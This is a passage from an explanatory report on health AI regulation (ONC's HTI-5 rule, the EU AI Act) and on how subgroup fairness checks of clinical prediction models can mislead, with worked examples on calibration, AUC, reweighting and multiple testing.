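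The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished both requirements in October 2026. Its new rule, HTI-5, cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few parts following on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

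ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule itself, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's more specific argument that clinicians rarely opened the labels. That is probably true, but hospital buyers and safety committees were the more important readers, as some public comments on the proposal pointed out. A large majority of comments opposed removing the labels.

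The two sets of rules were meant to work together. ONC's bound the companies that make the tools, and the Section 1557 rule binds the hospitals that use them. From 28 December a hospital will still have to make reasonable efforts to find risky tools, but it will get the information it needs only if its contract requires the vendor to provide it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can insist on these terms, but a rural clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

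The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring subgroup tests. Most AI that needs outside review as a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act. Roller and colleagues note that Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. Other articles cover training data, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

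But developers of such devices don't yet have to comply. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027 for these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers could still dispute which groups they have to report on, because the Act requires this reporting only "when appropriate".

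### Failures that only appear in use

Some failures, such as the widening gap among primary care doctors in the skin disease experiment, depend on what people do with the output, so no test of the model alone could have found them. A hospital can run a similar experiment with its own doctors before it buys a model, but this won't show how they will treat the advice after a year of working with it.

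Alerts can also change the data that later checks rely on. In the Bern intensive care unit, doctors ordered more laboratory tests after the model raised an alarm. If the model raises fewer alarms for one group of patients than for another that is equally ill, it can set off the cycle of undertesting that Chang, Sjoding and Wiens described. A silent trial can't detect this cycle because doctors don't see the alarms.

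Other failures come from events after the model is tested. Noori and colleagues reported that a model predicting which patients would attend their appointments performed worse during severe weather. A silent trial would have caught that only if a storm had occurred during the trial. A hospital may also switch to a more sensitive laboratory test, as two of the Toronto hospitals did. Vendors update their models too, so a hospital that tested one version may be using another a few months later. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree on a plan for future changes in advance.

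A model can also work perfectly and still help one group less, because patients may not go to the specialist, as in Rwanda, or a clinic may have nowhere to send people who test positive. A hospital can count available specialist appointments before deployment, which might prevent the worst of this, but it can't know in advance who will turn up.

Hospitals can find these failures only by recording what happens after they start using a tool. The government kept such records in Medicare's six-state trial of AI for approving treatment requests, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained some of them through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84% by approving more than half of the rest. The published figures aren't broken down by patient group, so nobody outside the programme can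 tell whose requests the AI most often got wrong.

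## When does a subgroup check mislead?

Comparing a tool's results between patient groups exposes many failures, but it can also show a large gap for a sound model or no gap for a harmful one. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain why by looking at the best possible model, which gives each patient the true rate of disease among people with the same recorded features, so more data wouldn't improve it. Its sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUC still usually differ between groups, because the groups differ in how common the disease is and how many members have its risk factors.

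### Two ways for groups to differ

Sometimes people with the same features have the same risk whichever group they belong to, but some features are more common in one group than in another. Suppose the only feature is a blood test with three possible results, and 1,000 people from each group take it.

| Test result | Risk of disease | Group A: people (cases) | Group B: people (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
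| Normal | 5% | 700 (35) | 300 (15) |
| Borderline | 20% | 200 (40) | 400 (80) |
| High | 60% | 100 (60) | 300 (180) |

The model gives everyone their exact risk, and the clinic treats people whose risk is above 30%, meaning only those with a high result. This threshold catches 60 of group A's 135 cases (44%) and 180 of group B's 275 (65%). It also wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people in group A and 17% in group B. The model would fail a test for equal error rates, even though no model could estimate risk better from this blood test. It is equally well calibrated in both groups, because 60 of every 100 people with a score of 60% are ill in each.

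In other cases, the disease looks the same in every group but is more common in one. Suppose 60% of ill people have a high result, 30% a borderline one and 10% a normal one, compared with 5%, 15% and 80% of healthy people. Groups A and B are equally large, and the disease affects 10% of A and 30% of B. The clinic treats people whose estimated risk is above 40%. A model that doesn't know a patient's group estimates that someone with a borderline result has a 33% risk of disease, so the clinic again treats only people with a high result. Sensitivity is 60% and the false-positive rate is 5% in both groups.

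As long as the model didn't use the patient's group, its error rates here would stay equal across groups however accurate it was, but its calibration would differ. Patients with a borderline result have an actual risk of 18% in group A and 46% in group B. Of every 1,000 people in group B, the clinic leaves 195 untreated although their risk is above its own threshold, and 90 of those 195 are ill.

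If the developers add the patient's group to the model's inputs, sensitivity in group B rises to 90% and its false-positive rate to 20%, while nothing changes for group A. The model now fails the test it used to pass because sensitivity differs by 30 points between the groups, even though group B's missed cases have fallen from 120 to 30 per 1,000 people.

Pfohl and colleagues examine six ways groups can differ, including diseases that produce different symptoms in different groups. In all six, the best model given the patient's group is calibrated within each group. The best model has equal error rates across groups only when the disease looks the same in each group but differs in prevalence, and the model isn't given the group. Leaving the group out makes little difference when the other inputs reveal it, as X-rays reveal a patient's sex.

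### Adjusting for the mix of patients

To find out whether a gap comes from the mix of patients, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation. The analyst picks a control variable, such as the test result, and reweights the whole population until that variable is distributed as it is in group A. The statistic of interest is

T = performance in group A − performance in the reweighted population

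In the blood test example, group A makes up 70% of people with a normal result, 33% of those with a borderline result and 25% of those with a high one. Weighting each person by the percentage for their result gives a population with 700 normal, 200 borderline and 100 high results. Its sensitivity is 44%, the same as group A's, so T is zero and the mix of test results accounts for the whole gap. If group A's actual sensitivity had been 30%, the other 14 points would have needed another explanation.

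The right control variable depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for test results works in the first example, but the second requires controlling for the diagnosis. Controlling for the model's own score tests calibration within groups.

The method gave the expected answers on simulated data. On California census records, features such as education and working hours explained much of the difference between racial groups in a model predicting who earns over $50,000, but generally not in one predicting who has public health insurance. Neither task is clinical, so we don't know how often the mix of patients explains gaps in medical models.

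A model can have a T of zero and still be inaccurate. Suppose a badly trained model gave everyone with a high blood test a risk of 10%. The clinic would miss all 180 cases among these patients in group B and all 60 in group A. Any difference between the groups would still vanish after controlling for the test result, because the model makes the same mistake for everyone with a high result. A calibration check would catch this error, but a useless model can still pass it. A model that gave every member of group B a risk of 27.5%, the group's average, would be perfectly calibrated there but couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

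### When the records leave people out

All these tests assume that the records represent the people the tool will serve. Pfohl and colleagues simulated unrepresentative records, which contained 80% of the healthy people in each group but only half of the ill people in the first group and a quarter in the second. For a person whose true risk is 20%, the best model built on those records would estimate the risk at about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second.

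That model would look perfectly calibrated in both groups if the developers tested it on more records from the same source. Reweighting the records wouldn't help, because the missing patients aren't in them. Only outside evidence about who is missing can correct the result. Undiagnosed cases lead to overstated sensitivity in a similar way.

A subgroup check can mislead when a person's chance of being in the data depends on both illness and group, as unequal access to care would produce. If that chance depends only on features the model uses, the best model's risk estimates remain correct for everyone, though its sensitivity or AUC may change. If it depends only on whether the person is ill, the estimates are wrong, but equally wrong in each group for people with the same score.

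### A higher AUC in the underserved group

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (October 2026), Ladhania, Ho and colleagues evaluated their model for predicting which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. The University of Michigan cohort had 24,040 patients, of whom 1,175 (4.9%) were Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients.

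The team had expected the opposite, because Black patients were scarce in the data and often have worse access to opioids than White patients. To investigate, they matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two White patients most similar in characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses. The AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two, and the difference from the AUC for Black patients was no longer statistically significant.

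The likely reason is that AUC is higher when risk varies more within a group. Suppose 20% of each of two groups have the outcome, and the model gives everyone their exact risk. In one group, half the people have a risk of 15% and half 25%, so cases and non-cases are hard to tell apart and the AUC is 0.58. In the other, half have a risk of 2% and half 38%, and the AUC is 0.78. The model is equally good in both groups. In Michigan, pain, other illnesses and predicted risk varied more among the Black patients than among the White patients.

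Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics explain much of the gap, but their figures support a weaker claim. Matching closed between 30% and 45% of the gap. The rest was not significant, partly because matching discarded most of the White patients, which widened the uncertainty. With one-to-one matching, the 95% interval for White patients ran from 0.83 to 0.94. They also tested a second model, for patients who had not been taking opioids before surgery. Its AUC was 0.71 in Black patients and 0.59 in White patients, a difference that was not significant even before matching (p = 0.075). If Black patients made up their usual share of that test set, the 0.71 is based on about 15 people with the outcome.

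Despite the higher AUC, the model had lower specificity in Black patients, meaning it correctly left unflagged a smaller share of those without the outcome. Long-term opioid use was more common among Black patients (26% against 20%), which probably raised their scores, so that more of them crossed the shared threshold and were incorrectly flagged. If doctors responded to a flag by prescribing less, some Black patients who would never have had a problem would get less pain relief.

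Subgroups with similar AUCs can also have different error rates. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a model on Boston chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images chosen to include many patients from five racial groups. The AUC for recognising X-rays without disease did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, but at the shared threshold the model wrongly cleared significantly different shares of ill patients in the two groups.

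Calibration within groups doesn't depend on the range of risk in this way, so *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) recommends it over AUC for judging whether a fertility model serves each group. None of the 48 studies in that review reported calibration within groups.

Matching can also hide a model's failures. In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models* (2020), matching men with women greatly reduced the differences between the sexes in models of death and kidney injury after surgery. But patients who had gynaecological or prostate operations had no counterparts of the other sex, so they contributed almost nothing to the result. A model could perform badly for these patients with little effect on the matched comparison.

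### Measures that don't add up across groups

For some measures, an auditor can work out the overall result from each group's result. Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies weighted by group size, and overall sensitivity is the average of their sensitivities weighted by the number of cases in each group.

AUC doesn't work this way because it compares pairs of patients, and many pairs contain one patient from each group. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens write it out in their paper on undertesting. With c for a group's share of all cases and h for its share of all healthy people,

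AUC = c_A h_A AUC_A + c_B h_B AUC_B + c_A h_B AUC_AB + c_B h_A AUC_BA

AUC_AB is the chance that a random case from group A scores higher than a random healthy person from group B, and AUC_BA is the same with the groups swapped.

Suppose two groups are the same size with equal prevalence, and the model has an AUC of 0.90 within each. But it scores group B so low that ill people from group B rank no higher than healthy people from group A, so AUC_BA is 0.50 and AUC_AB is about 0.99. The overall AUC is then 0.82. A programme that fills its places starting with the highest scores would miss many of group B's cases, and an auditor who compared only the two subgroup AUCs would see no difference between the groups.

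Comparing each group's cases with healthy people from both groups reveals the problem, giving 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The area under the precision-recall curve can't be calculated from subgroup figures either, because it depends on how patients from different groups rank against each other.

Calibration errors don't add up either, because one group's overestimates can cancel another's underestimates in the total.

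Other measures can't fairly be compared between groups. A model that labels every mole benign is 98% accurate in a group where 2% of moles are cancerous and 90% accurate where 10% are. In Sutariya and Petersen's test on skin images, accuracy differed significantly between groups, mostly for this reason, but AUC didn't.

Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, depends on the number of patients. It sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the size of the gap between predicted and observed risk across the bands. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 10%, and the model gives estimates very close to that. With 5,000 patients in ten bands, chance alone produces an average error of about one percentage point. With 50 patients it produces about 12 points, because a band of five people can only have an observed rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. A well-calibrated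 model will therefore look poorly calibrated for a small group unless the auditor uses a version of the measure that corrects for this.

### Small groups, many tests and broad categories

A subgroup comparison can easily rest on very few people. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* reports that a model predicting relapse into drinking had an AUC 0.13 lower (interval 0.06 to 0.22) for the 20 participants who were not White or were Hispanic than for the 131 who were non-Hispanic White. A gap in that range looks real for these participants, but 20 people can't represent every group the comparison combined.

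A subgroup check can also miss a gap because it has too few cases. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for auditing clinical models, points out that a clean audit looks the same whether the model has no gap, the smallest group is too small to show one, or the auditor examined the wrong characteristics.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a model treats 17 groups alike and an auditor runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is about 58%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues used in their search for hidden groups. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 17 groups a gap counts only if its p-value is below about 0.3%. The Holm–Bonferroni method in Sutariya and Petersen's software compares the smallest p-value with that limit, the next smallest with 5% divided by 16, and so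 on until one fails. It never finds fewer gaps than the Bonferroni correction and sometimes finds more.

Subgroup checks will miss some real failures, with or without a correction for multiple tests. Suppose a model catches 70% of cases in an underserved group and 85% in everyone else, and the test data contain 50 cases from that group and 1,000 from the rest. A single test would detect the gap about 76% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction for 17 tests lowers that to about 46%. A hospital that bought a tool to help one group should therefore name that group before seeing results and test it without the correction, and apply the correction only to groups it finds by searching. Sutariya and Petersen warn that choosing which groups to test after looking at the results makes the p-values meaningless.

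The result of a subgroup check also depends on the comparison group. Bissoto and colleagues compared each group with everyone else. Sutariya and Petersen's software compares each group with patients who differ on every characteristic that defines it, so it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. Two auditors using these different methods on the same model could report different gaps for the same women.

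A broad racial category can hide a failure even when it contains plenty of data. Suppose a category combines two communities. One supplies three quarters of the cases, and the model catches 88% of those but only 56% of the other community's. The category's overall sensitivity is 80%, which might meet a hospital's minimum standard. Splitting the category would reveal the problem but leave fewer cases in each part, so the hospital must choose between a wider margin of error and the risk of missing the failure.

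The category "Other" is often too mixed to act on. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* compared four models that predict hospital readmission, using data from 112,077 bowel cancer patients. It applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which flags a model if one group's rate of favourable predictions falls outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25 times another's. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", which made up less than 6% of the cohort and may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly. A hospital can't tell from that result which patients the models serve badly. The rule also doesn't measure prediction errors, and error rates differed significantly between racial groups in all four models.

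### Do these results excuse disparities?

A company whose tool misses more cases in an underserved group could use these arguments to claim that the gap reflects the patients and not the model. Whether that claim holds depends on what the analyst adjusted for. If Black patients arrive for surgery in more pain because earlier doctors undertreated them, matching them with White patients in equal pain removes the effect of the undertreatment from the comparison. Similarly, adjusting for cost would have made the care-management score look fair. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the label is sound, the data represent the patients, and predicting accurately for each group serves fairness.

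Missed patients also go untreated whether or not the gap can be explained, including 75 of group A's 135 cases in the blood test example. The explanation is still useful because it shows that retraining the model on the same test won't help and that group A needs a better test for people with normal or borderline results.

A hospital can guard against a false defence by asking for the raw gap alongside the adjusted one, with a list of the variables adjusted for and the reason for each. It should also ask for the number of cases and missed cases in each group, with intervals. No adjustment should waive the minimum sensitivity the hospital set before testing. Calibration curves for each group should use an outcome that doesn't depend on who got care. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a plot of the risk estimates for people with and without the outcome. Drawing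 this plot separately for each group would show whether a low AUC comes from a narrow range of risk.

They also count a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, among the essentials. For a decision threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

In the second example, where the clinic treats people whose predicted risk is above 40%, the model that ignored the patient's group had equal error rates across groups and a net benefit of 0.157 in group B. The model that used the patient's group had unequal error rates and a net benefit of 0.177 in group B, equivalent to finding 20 more cases per 1,000 people with no extra false alarms. Because net benefit also depends on prevalence, a hospital should use it to compare the tool with current care within one group, not to compare one group with another.

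Severe failures tend to show up even after all of these adjustments. Daneshjou and colleagues tried to match the lesions on light and dark skin, but DeepDerm still caught a much smaller share of the cancers on dark skin. The 95% intervals for its sensitivity were 55% to 80% on light skin and 13% to 37% on dark skin, and the difference would remain significant after a correction for a thousand tests.
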